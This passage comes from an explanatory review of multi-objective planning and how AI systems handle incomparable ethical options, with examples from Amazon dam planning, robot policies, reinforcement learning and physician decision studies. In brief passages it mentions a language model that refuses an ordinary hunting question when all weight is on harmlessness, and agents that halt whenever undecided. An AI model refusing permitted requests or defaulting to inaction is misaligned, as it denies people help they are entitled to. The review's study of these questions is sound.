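The first step holds because rounding only lowers scores, and the last holds because rounding lowers them by at most a fraction $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon = 0.1$, then for every plan on the exact front, the menu contains a plan that scores at least 90% as high on every objective.

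With $n$ nodes and $m$ objectives, the worst-case running time grows at most in proportion to $(n/\varepsilon)^{2m}$. This is manageable as the network grows if the number of objectives is fixed, but each extra objective multiplies the bound by $(n/\varepsilon)^2$, which is about 22 million for the Amazon tree with $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Actual running times grow much more slowly than this bound. With energy and connectivity as the only objectives, the algorithm found the exact front for the whole Amazon, which contains 38,459 plans, in under five hours.

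Most of the running time is spent finding dominated plans. In *Boosting Efficiency for Computing the Pareto Frontier on Tree Structured Networks*, Gomes-Selman, Shi and colleagues sort the plans by one objective and split the list in half. No plan in the worse half can dominate a plan in the better half, so the algorithm only has to check whether plans in the better half dominate plans in the worse half, and it can ignore the objective it used for sorting. It repeats the split until only two objectives are left, when a single pass through a sorted list is enough. This made the algorithm a hundred to a thousand times faster in practice.

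In *Scaling Up Pareto Optimization for Tree Structures with Affine Transformations*, Grimson, Almeida and colleagues (2024) sped up the computation by a further factor of more than ten in some cases, without losing the guarantee. They used the faster method to add floating solar panels to the dam plans, which shifted the Pareto front towards more energy.

Optimizing for six objectives at once remains difficult. When Bai and colleagues ran the tree algorithm on the whole Amazon with all six, they had to set $\varepsilon$ to 1.25, and the run still took more than ten days. At that setting the algorithm guarantees nothing, because $1-\varepsilon$ is negative. Flecker and colleagues describe their algorithm as having guarantees of optimality, but the guarantee may be very loose for all six objectives.

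Bai and colleagues instead solve many smaller problems and pool the results. Their expansion method runs the algorithm on energy plus each pair, or each trio, of the environmental objectives. Their compression method merges some objectives into weighted sums so that the algorithm runs on fewer. To compare methods, they divided the range of possible scores into cells 1% wide and counted the undominated cells that each method reached. For the whole Amazon, the pooled methods reached 12,044 of these cells and the direct algorithm reached none.

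The pooled results have no guarantee of their own, and both methods can miss compromises. Bai and colleagues give an example with three objectives in which optimising two at a time finds only the edges of the front, much as picking the best treatment on each objective missed the new drug. Merging objectives into weighted sums can miss plans that lie in dents in the front.

### What the dam study found

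For a target of 80 gigawatts, Flecker and colleagues found about 30 undominated portfolios of dams, with very different environmental effects. For example, a portfolio planned only for river connectivity would trap far more sediment than one planned only to limit sediment trapping, though both would supply the same power. To choose between them, someone has to decide how much a connected river matters compared with fertile floodplains, but the algorithm can find the portfolios without that decision.

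The same method shows how much hydropower earlier planning gave up. The basin lost less than 10% of its connectivity between 1914, when the first dam was built, and 2012. Two large dams on the Madeira River and the Belo Monte dam on the Xingu then increased fragmentation by nearly 40% within a decade. Flecker and colleagues compared the existing dams with the best combinations planners could have chosen from all 509 sites at the start. Coordinated planning could have produced up to four times as much hydropower with no more loss of connectivity than today.

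This comparison relies on hindsight and covers only connectivity. A system with four times the power might have done worse on sediment or fish diversity. For flow regulation and the other objectives, the existing dams are much closer to the best possible result.

A dam's merits also depend heavily on which objective the planner considers. About 60% of the proposed dams appear in every optimal portfolio for some environmental objectives and in none for others. When the algorithm optimizes for all the objectives together, few dams appear in most of the optimal portfolios.

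The menu also depends on the area the planner considers. When Flecker and colleagues looked at energy and sediment in the Tapajós basin alone, 70 of its 144 proposed dams appeared in at least half of the optimal portfolios. When they looked at the whole Amazon, 142 did. The Tapajós carries little sediment, so its dams look much better next to dams in the sediment-rich rivers of the Andes. In the western Amazon, the same change reduced the number from 36 of 114 dams to 21. A menu can therefore be correct for the options it covers and still mislead people about whether a dam is a good idea.

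National borders cause a similar problem. Flecker and colleagues found that when each country plans its own dams optimally, the combined result does worse on at least one environmental objective than coordinated planning. Many dams in Ecuador, for instance, look better in a plan for the whole basin than in a national one. But the study leaves out earthquake risk and the distance that electricity must travel, both of which could count against dams there.

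Flecker and colleagues recommend their method as a first filter to remove especially harmful projects, before local people help decide where dams should go. They acknowledge that a full plan also needs political, economic and social objectives, and that climate change and cheaper wind and solar power could change the trade-offs. Their method doesn't require an exchange rate between objectives, but planners still choose which objectives to measure, and that choice can cause the algorithm to discard a plan. If two plans score the same on five of the six objectives and one produces slightly more power, the algorithm discards the other, even if it would displace far fewer people.

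### Keeping the menu short

Menus tend to grow with the number of objectives because each added objective gives an option another way to avoid being dominated. If two options have unrelated scores and no ties, the chance that one dominates the other is $2/2^m$ with $m$ objectives, which is 50% for two objectives and about 3% for six. In the medical example, leaving out cost would shorten the menu from four treatments to three because the new drug would then dominate monitoring.

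The Amazon menus show how fast this growth can be. The three-objective menus cover energy, connectivity and earthquake risk, and the four-objective menus add sediment.

| Objectives | Plans with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ | Plans with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 1,976 | 19,955 |
| Four | 23,019 | 491,578 |

With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the four-objective menu has more than two million plans. Nobody can read a menu that long, so the designer needs ways to shorten it.

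One approach is to keep a single representative of each group of similar options. Wu and colleagues also tried dividing the range of possible scores into cells whose upper limits are 10% above their lower limits, and using a standard optimisation program to find one plan in each cell that contains any. Removing dominated plans left 257 for the three-objective problem instead of 19,955, and the method took about 17 seconds instead of 1.7 hours. The plans were further from the exact front than those from the tree algorithm, but Gomes-Selman and colleagues later improved the method so that its plans lay on the exact front in their test.

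The width of the cells is partly an ethical choice. A 10% difference may be unimportant in a hospital's costs but important in a patient's remaining years. The designer can use narrower cells for objectives where small differences matter, but this makes the menu longer.

People can also shorten the menu by saying what they already know about their preferences. Hayes and colleagues recommend collecting this information before running the algorithm, so that it doesn't waste time on options that nobody would choose. Suppose the patient can't give an exact exchange rate between suffering and years of life, but is sure that avoiding one point of suffering is worth at least half a year. The new drug gives two fewer years than surgery but avoids four points of suffering, which are worth at least two years, and it costs less. It therefore ranks above surgery, and the menu shrinks to the new drug,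 palliative care and monitoring.

Fixed requirements, such as the 80-gigawatt target, also help, but the algorithm must apply them before it removes dominated options. Suppose the new drug dominates the older one, but the patient is allergic to it. A program that removed dominated treatments first would discard the older drug, then discard the new one because of the allergy, leaving the patient with neither. If it checked for allergies first, the older drug would stay on the menu.

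In *Constraint-aware Pareto Optimization for Tree-Structured Networks*, Grimson, Qu and colleagues (2025) found the same problem when planning dams in Colombia's Magdalena basin. They set lower and upper limits on energy production, based on targets for reaching net-zero emissions by 2050. Plans outside the limits sometimes dominated plans within them, so an algorithm that ignored the limits could miss plans that belonged on the menu. They therefore built the limits into the search.

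Shortening a menu can also hide differences that none of the objectives measure. Two portfolios of dams might have nearly identical scores but flood different valleys, perhaps in different countries. An algorithm that keeps one plan per cell would discard one of them more or less arbitrarily. The designer could instead show one plan per cell at first and keep the others available for closer inspection. Flecker and colleagues built an interactive viewer, Amazon EcoVistas, partly because people cannot picture trade-offs in six dimensions.

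## Planning when the outcomes of actions are uncertain

The medical example gave the treatments fixed scores, as if their outcomes were certain. In practice, a treatment only makes some outcomes more likely than others. A planner therefore has to compare probability distributions over outcomes, and a partial order on the outcomes doesn't determine how to compare them.

Suppose an illness threatens a patient's sight and hearing, and there are two treatments. Keeping both senses is the best outcome and losing both is the worst, but the patient can't rank keeping only sight against keeping only hearing.

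| Outcome | Cautious treatment | Bold treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps both | 0 | 0.3 |
| Keeps only sight | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Keeps only hearing | 0.3 | 0 |
| Loses both | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Only the bold treatment can save both senses, but it is also more likely to save neither. The probabilities come from an abstract example in *Preference-Based Planning in Stochastic Environments* (Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu, 2024), which compares three rules for extending a partial order on outcomes to distributions over those outcomes.

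### Three rules, three answers

Under all three rules, a planner checks the probability of certain sets of outcomes. One distribution ranks above another if it makes every one of these sets at least as likely and at least one of them more likely. The rules differ in which sets they use:

- Weak ordering: for each outcome, the set of outcomes at least as good as it.
- Weak* ordering: for each outcome, the set that remains after removing it and everything it is at least as good as.
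- Strong ordering: every set that includes, along with any outcome in it, all the outcomes at least as good.

For the patient, this leaves four sets to check.

| Set of outcomes | Cautious | Bold | Orderings that use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps both senses | 0 | 0.3 | weak, strong |
| Keeps sight, with or without hearing | 0.5 | 0.5 | all three |
| Keeps hearing, with or without sight | 0.3 | 0.3 | all three |
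| Keeps at least one sense | 0.8 | 0.5 | weak*, strong |

The weak ordering ranks the bold treatment higher, the weak* ordering ranks the cautious one higher, and the strong ordering leaves them incomparable. (Rahmani and colleagues print 1 instead of 0.8 in their calculation for the strong ordering, but their conclusion is still correct.)

A little algebra shows what separates the rules. Switching from the bold treatment to the cautious one takes 0.3 of probability from each of the extreme outcomes and adds 0.3 to each of the middle ones. So under a utility function $u$, the cautious treatment is better exactly when

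$$u(\text{only sight}) + u(\text{only hearing}) > u(\text{both}) + u(\text{neither}).$$

This is true for anyone who thinks losing a second sense is worse than losing the first. The weak* ordering in effect considers only utility functions on which the second loss is at least as bad as the first, and the weak ordering considers only those on which the first is at least as bad as the second. The strong ordering considers every utility function that respects the patient's ranking of the four outcomes.

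The choice of rule is therefore ethical. *Probabilistic Planning with Partially Ordered Preferences over Temporal Goals* (Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu, 2022) used only the weak ordering, which would commit this patient to a 50% chance of losing both senses. A designer could instead ask the patient how bad the second loss would be, or use the strong ordering and keep both treatments available. If the patient could rank all four outcomes, the three rules would always give the same result, so the problem arises only because some outcomes are incomparable.

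### Planning for a robot bee

Most plans involve a series of decisions. The usual model is a Markov decision process, which specifies the possible states of the world, the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each possible next state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a single policy can lead to many outcomes, each with some probability.

In Rahmani and colleagues' main example, Bob has a robot bee that pollinates his tulips, daisies and orchids. Tulips have the shortest lives, so the best outcome is to pollinate them first and then at least one other type. The worst is to pollinate no tulips and at most one other type. Two outcomes fall in between, and Bob can't rank them against each other. One is to pollinate only tulips, and the other is to pollinate two types but start with daisies or orchids.

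A planner can't tell these outcomes apart just by looking at the garden at the end. If the robot has pollinated tulips and daisies, the result depends on which came first. Rahmani and colleagues handle this as follows:

1. Write each goal as a formula in a logic that can express conditions such as "eventually" and "until".
2. Convert each formula into an automaton, a simple machine that changes state when a relevant event happens.
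3. Run these automata side by side, so that their combined state records which goals the robot has met so far. Bob's garden needs only six combined states.
4. Add this record to the state of the garden, so that a policy can take the robot's history into account.
5. Create one objective for each set in the chosen ordering, namely the probability of finishing with an outcome in that set.

They prove that if a policy is Pareto-optimal for these objectives, no other policy ranks above it under the chosen ordering. Existing software for multi-objective problems can therefore find such policies. The strong ordering can require a lot of computation, though. With ten incomparable outcomes between the best and the worst, it requires 1,024 objectives, while the weak and weak* orderings require 11 each.

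The method has a flaw when one run can meet several incomparable goals. For each run, the planner keeps only the most preferred goals that the run meets. It ranks one run at least as high as another if every goal kept for the first is at least as good as some goal kept for the second. Suppose saving the soldiers and saving the civilians are incomparable goals. A run that saves only the soldiers ranks at least as high as a run that saves both groups, because saving the soldiers is at least as good as itself. The reverse doesn't hold, because saving the civilians is not at least as good as saving the soldiers. So the planner ranks saving only the soldiers above saving both groups. The problem doesn't arise in Bob's garden, because his four outcomes exclude one another. Elsewhere, a designer can avoid it by listing "save both" as a separate, better goal.

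In the experiment, the robot's battery lasts 12 steps. The robot has to hide whenever a bird enters its cell, and it can't pollinate in the rain. For each ordering, Rahmani and colleagues drew 1,000 random sets of weights for the objectives and computed a policy for each set. No policy dominated another for the same ordering. Here are three of these policies for the weak ordering.

| Tulips, then another type | Two types, tulips not first | Only tulips | Worst outcome |
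|---|---|---|---|
| 6.8% | 80.6% | 11.9% | 0.7% |
| 20.1% | 35.7% | 43.2% | 1.0% |
| 23.9% | 1.1% | 74.1% | 0.9% |

Whatever the weights, no policy had more than a 25% chance of the best outcome, because reaching it takes at least 12 steps and any delay rules it out.

Rahmani and colleagues then made the robot's movements unreliable, so it reached the intended cell only 70% of the time. They weighted every objective equally, which implies a value for Bob's two middle outcomes on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

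| Ordering | Implied value of a middle outcome | Best outcome | Two types, tulips not first | Only tulips | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1/3 | 0.8% | 82.1% | 12.0% | 5.1% |
| Strong | 1/2 | 0.2% | 93.1% | 2.6% | 4.1% |
| Weak* | 2/3 | 0.0% | 95.3% | 0.7% | 4.0% |

When the robot moved reliably, equal weights produced the same results under all three orderings, with a 69.9% chance of pollinating only tulips. With unreliable movement, the robot nearly always starts with the other flowers, and the ordering affects how readily it gives up a slim chance of the best outcome to avoid the worst. Equal weights also treat the two middle outcomes as equally good, though Bob never said they were. Returning only one of these policies would impose that judgement on him.

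### Learning a set of policies by trial and error

Bob's planner had the probability of every event in the garden. An agent without these probabilities can use reinforcement learning instead. In Q-learning, a classic method, the agent estimates the total future reward for each action in each state and corrects its estimates after every step.

*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning using Sets of Pareto Dominating Policies* (Van Moffaert and Nowé, 2014) replaced that one number with a set of vectors, one for each undominated way of continuing. Suppose an action immediately saves two soldiers and leads to a state from which the agent could save either four soldiers and four civilians, or ten civilians. The action's set then contains $(6,4)$ and $(2,10)$. The agent pools the sets for all the actions in a state, removes the dominated vectors and passes the rest back to earlier states. After training,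 a person can choose a vector and the agent can follow the policy that achieves it.

This method, Pareto Q-learning, can find the options that weighted sums miss, but the sets can become enormous. If an agent makes 20 decisions, each between two incomparable actions, there may be more than a million undominated combinations. *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the true Pareto set usually can't be obtained. Newer methods therefore look for a limited set of good policies.

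Researchers often judge such a set by its hypervolume. With two objectives, this is the area that the set dominates, measured from a chosen reference point. Rescue plan B saves four soldiers and four civilians, so its area from $(0,0)$ is $4 \times 4 = 16$. Adding plan A (ten soldiers) and plan C (ten civilians) leaves the area at 16, because each scores zero on one objective. If the reference point is $(-1,-1)$, adding them raises the area from 25 to 37. A high hypervolume therefore doesn't guarantee that the set includes the options that matter most to the people choosing.

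Training a separate neural network for every trade-off is slow, and problems with three or more objectives can require thousands of networks. *MO-Playground* (Janwani, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a "hypernetwork" on thousands of simulated robots at once. The hypernetwork takes the weights on the objectives as input and outputs the parameters of a policy network.

They compared it with two earlier methods on five simulated robots. They measured how long each of the three methods took to reach the lowest of their final hypervolumes. Their method was 26 to 271 times faster than the earlier method that runs its simulations on ordinary processors. It was up to 19 times faster than the one that uses graphics processors, but slower on the simplest robot. Its final hypervolume was the highest on all five robots, by 54% on the humanoid but only 0.2% on the simplest robot.

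Janwani and colleagues also trained a simulated walking humanoid in about two hours and eleven minutes, using six objectives that included energy efficiency, smoothness and arm swinging. An earlier project took five days to train a different robot with seven objectives. The humanoid walked faster and more efficiently when it swung its arms, a connection the designers had not built in. But the method uses weighted sums, so it can't find policies on concave parts of the Pareto front. The designer must also define every objective in advance, which is hard for qualities such as how natural a walk looks.

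### Language models with adjustable priorities

Developers can also train one language model to follow different priorities. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) puts the weight of each quality in the prompt, with instructions such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". During training, the model answers under many sets of weights, and its reward is the weighted sum of its scores for each quality.

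The model's results depend heavily on which weights it is trained on. Training mostly on balanced weights worked for harmlessness and helpfulness, but for humour and helpfulness it left the model with a very narrow range of trade-offs. Lee and colleagues therefore keep adjusting the mix during training, so that the model trains more on the weights where it currently performs worst.

Training with Lee and colleagues' method took 8.95 GPU hours (hours of work for one graphics processor), compared with 101.94 for eleven separate models and about 18.5 to 20.4 for four other alternatives. Two of these four train one model per objective and then blend the models' parameters. Lee and colleagues' method had the highest hypervolume on all three pairs of objectives they report it for. It also did better than every alternative on the worst-served weights, which they compared for two of the pairs. These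 tests used a small model from 2023, so training a current leading model would take many more GPU hours.

In one example, a user asks which animals they can hunt for fun. The model lists animals when all the weight is on helpfulness, lists animals and adds advice about licences and local laws when the weights are equal, and refuses to answer when all the weight is on harmlessness.

*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) changes the weights during training, and the resulting models dominated those trained with fixed weights after fewer training steps. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) approximates the Pareto front from existing data without requiring users to supply weights. That would suit someone who can't say whether harmlessness should get 80% of the weight or 60%. The same person could also use Lee and colleagues'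 model to compare answers produced under several weights.

### When a good average hides bad episodes

All these methods can go wrong by averaging too early. Suppose a designer again scores each rescue by the smaller of the two counts, soldiers saved and civilians saved. The average result of a coin toss between plans A and C then scores 5, although every actual toss scores 0. Plan B always scores 4. If $G$ is the vector of results from one episode (one complete run of a task) and $u$ is the scoring rule, then the coin toss wins under the first of these criteria and plan B wins under the second:

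$$u(\mathbb{E}[G]) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}[u(G)].$$

Scoring the average outcome and averaging the scores of individual outcomes give the same result for a weighted sum, but can give different results for other scores. Hayes and colleagues use commuting to illustrate when to use each method. If an employer only cares that an employee is usually on time, early days can make up for late ones, so it makes sense to score the average. If the employer fines the employee for every late arrival, each day needs its own score.

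Ethical violations often resemble the fines. An agent that kills one harmless creature in half its episodes averages 0.5 kills per episode, and so does an agent that kills ten in 5% of its episodes and none in the rest.

In *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) studied this in Craftax, a survival game where agents gather resources and fight monsters. In one test, agents could get food easily by killing harmless animals, which counted as a violation, or ethically by growing plants. They compared four kinds of training: fixed penalties, weighted sums, a penalty that adjusts until the average number of violations meets a limit, and a budget for each episode.

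With a budget of one, an agent's game points count only as long as it has killed no more than one animal in that episode. Each step's reward is the change it makes to the episode's score, and these changes add up to the final score. The agent also sees its running totals, because its best next action may depend on whether it has used up its budget.

All four methods offered much the same trade-offs between average points and average violations. An agent with no ethical training scored 37.1 points and killed an animal in 95% of its episodes. Singh and colleagues then compared three agents with similar scores over about 2,400 episodes each.

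| Training | Average points | Episodes with more than one kill | Average kills in the worst tenth of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget of one per episode | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Adjustable penalty | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Weighted sum | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The comparison with the weighted sum exaggerates the benefit, because the weighted-sum agent's average rate of violations was almost twice as high as the budget agent's. The adjustable penalty is a fairer comparison, since its average points and violations were almost the same as the budget's. The improvement over it is real but small. The agent with a budget of one still killed an animal in about half its episodes, so an agent can stay within its budget and still behave badly.

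The gap was wider in a second test, which limited how much wood an agent could harvest. The budget agent went more than one unit over the limit in 10% of episodes, compared with 55% for the adjustable penalty. This evidence is weaker because the agents had little reason to use their budgets and one training run collapsed. In a third test, about attacking distant monsters, even the agent with no ethical training almost never broke the rule, so the test could not distinguish between the methods.

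Singh and colleagues also checked whether the budget agent did better only because it could see its running totals. They gave the same information to an agent trained with a weighted sum, and its worst episodes barely improved. The training objective therefore seems to explain the difference, though all the results come from one game and three training runs per setting.

Average scores can hide similar problems in language models. For *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote 91 prompts in which values conflicted, people could reasonably disagree, or important information was missing. For example, a security expert might ask for code to analyse a vulnerability without showing that they have permission to test the system. Only 13.7% of the 364 answers from four models dealt with the difficulty properly, for instance by asking for the missing information. Many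 of the others would have looked helpful or suitably cautious on an ordinary test. The prompts were deliberately difficult, so this figure is weak evidence of how often models fail in everyday use.

A menu of policies can mislead people in the same way if it lists only averages. Two rescue policies might lose the same number of lives on average, even though one occasionally loses everyone. The designer could distinguish these policies by adding the result in the worst tenth of episodes as another objective, but this would usually make the menu longer.

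## Choosing from the menu

A person or an algorithm must still choose an option from the menu. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley lists six things an agent could do when a partial order leaves its best options incomparable, and concedes that none is ideal. For example, a rescue team might be able to save either ten soldiers or ten civilians, and the agent might rank neither plan above the other.

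- It could do nothing, but then all twenty people may die.
- It could ask a person. This fails if nobody can answer in time, and the person may be just as torn.
- It could choose at random. Both groups then have a chance, but nobody can give the losing group a reason for the result.
- It could search harder for a clearly better plan. A plan that saves all twenty would settle the question, but searching takes time, and it is pointless if the algorithm has already found the whole Pareto front.
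- It could treat the plans as equally good. That turns indecision back into a tie, so a trivial advantage, such as saving a vehicle along with the soldiers, would decide who lives.
- It could do research to break the tie, which Eckersley suggests only for very capable agents. Research might remove a doubt about which plan is right, but probably not quickly, and it can't uncover a correct ranking if there isn't one.

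Doing nothing has consequences, so the designer should score it like any other option. In the rescue example, both plans dominate doing nothing. In the Amazon example, building no more dams would avoid all the new environmental damage, so it may well belong on the Pareto front. An agent that stops whenever it is undecided in effect ranks the status quo above every contested change, perhaps without anyone having intended it.

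### Acting on a lead

An uncertain ordering gives an agent more information, and Eckersley proposes two rules for using it. Under the first, the agent takes the option most likely to be best if its probability exceeds the runner-up's by a margin $\delta$, and otherwise asks for supervision. Under the second, the agent draws at random from the options that are sufficiently likely to be best, weighting each by that probability.

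In the earlier rescue example, plan A saves ten soldiers, plan B saves four people from each group and plan C saves ten civilians. The designer has credence 0.5 in the ranking A > B > C, 0.3 in C > B > A and 0.2 in B > A > C. Plan A is best with probability 0.5, C with 0.3 and B with 0.2. A leads C by 0.2, so the agent carries out A if $\delta$ is 0.1 and asks a person if $\delta$ is 0.3. Under the second rule, a cutoff of 0.25 excludes B. The agent then chooses A with probability $0.5/0.8 = 62.5\%$ and C with probability 37.5%.

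If the same choice came up a thousand times, the first rule with $\delta = 0.1$ would save the soldiers every time, while the second would save the civilians about 375 times. Eckersley accepts that any rule will sometimes violate an ethical constraint, at least by inaction. He argues that, with sampling, the violations will not systematically favour the same objectives, though a series of draws may be inconsistent. The cutoff also excludes far-fetched theories, which would otherwise be drawn eventually.

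The size of $\delta$ determines how often the agent asks. Here are five decisions with invented probabilities, starting with the one above.

| Decision | Most likely to be best | Runner-up | Lead | Agent asks if $\delta$ is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

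With $\delta = 0.1$ the agent refers one of the five decisions to a person, with $\delta = 0.4$ it refers three, and with $\delta = 0.9$ it refers all five. A designer could choose $\delta$ to match the number of referrals the staff can handle, but then staffing would determine which ethical doubts a person sees.

Both rules count only first places, which causes problems. Plan B is first or second in every ranking and beats C with probability 0.7, yet the sampling rule discards B and keeps C. Listing variants of a plan separately can also change the result. Suppose rescuers can carry out plan A by two routes, and the credence that A is best is split equally between them. Each version is now best with probability 0.25, so C becomes the plan most likely to be best, with probability 0.3. If $\delta$ is 0.04, the agent carries out C, although either version of A beats C with probability 0.7.

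The margin doesn't depend on the stakes either. The agent would ask a question that hardly matters if two nearly identical treatments each had a 50% chance of being best, but it could go ahead with something irreversible on a lead of 0.5. Eckersley contrasts his thresholds with a method that marks certain situations as critical in advance. A designer could combine the two by setting a higher $\delta$ for those situations.

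### Asking once and reusing the answer

A person who has to settle the same dilemma every day will soon stop paying attention. In *Learning to identify and settle dilemmas through contextual user preferences*, Chaput, Matignon and Guillermin (2023) designed an agent that asks about a dilemma once and then applies the answer to similar cases. They tested it in a simulated energy grid where each agent manages a building. The agent observes 11 quantities, such as the energy available, and sets six that control how the building uses its battery, the local grid and the national grid. Its four objectives are the residents' well-being, affordability, equity and environmental sustainability.

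The first task was to define a dilemma. *Identifying and addressing dilemmas with contextualized user preferences*, a chapter of Chaput's thesis, describes an initial definition that included any situation with more than one undominated action. Under this definition, every situation was a dilemma. For example, an action that scores 0.900001 on one objective and 0 on the other three is undominated even next to an action that scores 0.9 on all four.

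The final version uses thresholds that the user sets. For each objective, the agent divides an action's learned score by the score it would have had if every reward had been as high as possible. An action is acceptable if these ratios reach the user's threshold on every objective, and a situation is a dilemma if no action is acceptable. Suppose a user wants at least 80% for well-being and 75% for sustainability. If one action reaches 90% for well-being and 50% for sustainability, and the other reaches 60% and 85%, the situation is a dilemma. Users can also set alternative thresholds. Someone who would settle for 50% sustainability if well-being reached 90% would find the first action acceptable, and the agent would carry it out without asking.

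The method has two phases:

1. In a training phase, the agent learns actions under five sets of weights, one balanced and four that each concentrate on a single objective. It tries the actions in each state about equally often, so that their scores are comparable.
2. Once deployed, it checks each situation for an acceptable action. If there are several, it takes the one with the highest total score.
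3. If there are none, it removes dominated actions, then removes any action whose six settings are all within 3% of another's.
4. It shows the user the remaining actions, with graphs of their settings and their expected effect on each objective.
5. The user picks an action and sets a lower and upper limit for each of the 11 observations. These limits define a context.
6. Whenever a later dilemma falls within those limits, the agent repeats the chosen action.

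Of the 45 possible actions at each step, between 5 and 28 were undominated. Removing near-duplicates left between two and seven, with an average of four. Over 10,000 steps the agent asked 42 questions, most of them in the first 50 steps.

This is encouraging, but the only user was one of the researchers. The number of questions also depends on how wide the user makes each context. Someone who set every limit to its extreme would be asked only once. The 42 questions show that the agent can ask rarely, but nobody checked whether the user would have made the same choices in the other 9,958 decisions.

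The simulation didn't test much how well the agent detects dilemmas either, because the thresholds were so high that every step counted as a dilemma. The thesis chapter treats this as a worst case and argues that high thresholds are safer than low ones. Thresholds that are too high make the agent ask too many questions, but ones that are too low let it settle real conflicts by adding up the scores, which brings back a scalar objective without the user noticing.

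A dilemma can also arise when the user is unavailable. The chapter suggests that the agent could then take a default action, chosen at random or by average score, and list the dilemma for the user to settle later. This works much better for a heating system, where the effects of a bad choice soon pass, than for a hospital.

### Priorities that change with the context

A designer can instead set the priorities for each context before the agent starts work. *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian, 2025) does this for an underwater robot that collects chemical samples. When the robot carries samples near coral, avoiding damage comes first, then delivering the samples, then saving battery power. Saving battery power comes first in eddy currents, and delivery comes first everywhere else. If a place fits more than one context,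 the robot uses the priorities of the highest-ranked context, and coral ranks highest of all.

Their planner works out a separate policy for each context and then joins the policies. This can trap the robot in a loop, for instance if one policy sends it out of an area and the neighbouring policy sends it back. The planner therefore looks for places from which the robot can never reach its goal. It revises the policies of the lowest-priority contexts first and changes higher-priority ones only if the loop persists.

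The table shows how often the agent reached its goal in three simulated settings. For the last column, the planner had to infer the contexts from ten routes taken by a simulated expert.

| Setting | Contexts known, loops not repaired | Contexts known, loops repaired | Contexts inferred, loops repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underwater robot | 88.4% | 100% | 97.2% |
| Warehouse robot | 83% | 100% | 96.4% |
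| Taxi | 95.2% | 100% | 62.8% |

Changing the order by context partly answers Knoks and Slavkovik's objection that a lexicographic ranking keeps the same order in every situation. But within any one context, even the smallest benefit to the coral still outweighs any delay to the samples.

The planner also has no dilemmas to resolve, because someone has already completely ordered the objectives for every context. That makes it fast and predictable, which helps when nobody is available to ask. With Chaput and colleagues' agent, people decide when a conflict arises, so they can look at the actual options first. Rustagi and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the contexts and their priorities is an ethical matter as well as a technical one. The poor result for the taxi suggests that inferring them from behaviour is risky.

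### What people do with several options

All of this assumes that people choose well from a menu, but they may be tired or short of time, or may go along with whatever the machine seems to recommend. Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon (2024), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning: an ethical perspective*, point out that most algorithms leave people to pick from the Pareto front without help, which is especially hard with more than three objectives, when the front is difficult to draw.

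A longer list might make people avoid deciding. In an experiment by Donald Redelmeier and Eldar Shafir, 47% of physicians departed from an existing plan when they had one alternative, but only 28% did when they had two. *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians* (Altinger, Maher and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite result from a randomised trial with 402 American physicians. Each physician considered one patient with hip pain and one with back pain, and could keep the current plan or add or switch to an anti-inflammatory drug. Physicians offered one such drug departed from the plan in 44% of decisions, compared with 62% for those offered two or more.

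The extra drugs were deliberately similar in risks and benefits. In the back-pain case, where the current plan was an opioid, the share choosing an anti-inflammatory rose from 30.5% with one on the list to 55.2% with two, then stayed about the same with three or four. The longer list therefore influenced people's choices without paralysing them. An algorithm that lists several similar options of one kind may also draw people towards that kind. Altinger and colleagues also cite an experiment in which physicians chose aggressive treatments 11 percentage points less often when those treatments shared a single line and the preferred ones each had their own.

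People may also be unable to tell good options from bad ones. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 critical-care physicians four to six difficult cases each. The physicians chose among 14 to 16 combinations of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. The researchers randomly assigned each physician to see one recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid, but gave no advice for one case. Five specialists had rated every choice beforehand.

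| Advice | Optimal choices by physicians | Optimal choices if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | not applicable |
| One recommendation | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Only the difference between one recommendation and options to avoid was statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that a menu is worse than a recommendation, or that either is better than no advice. But it suggests why the menu didn't help. Physicians who saw options to consider chose one of them 38.5% of the time, compared with 15.6% for unaided physicians, and they were no more likely to do so when the options were good. Those who saw a single poor recommendation often moved to a neighbouring treatment, which was usually a better choice. Some physicians who saw several options were frustrated to see opposing suggestions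 with similar confidence.

Sivaraman and colleagues suggest showing the most direct advice first and letting people open the other options. That makes sense when the options differ only in how likely they are to work, as in their study, where the model ranked treatments by estimated risk of death. It is more questionable when the options serve different values. If surgery appears first and palliative care is behind a button, this order already favours a longer life over less suffering.

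Time is limited too. The physicians took a median of 106 seconds per case. At that pace, a system that referred 200 decisions a day would occupy one person for nearly six hours. People may cope by deferring to the system. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) summarises earlier findings that people rely more on an AI system when a task is complex or uncertain, even if they trust it no more than before. Difficult ethical choices are complex and uncertain almost by definition. The paper also cites findings that explanations can increase reliance on right and wrong answers alike.

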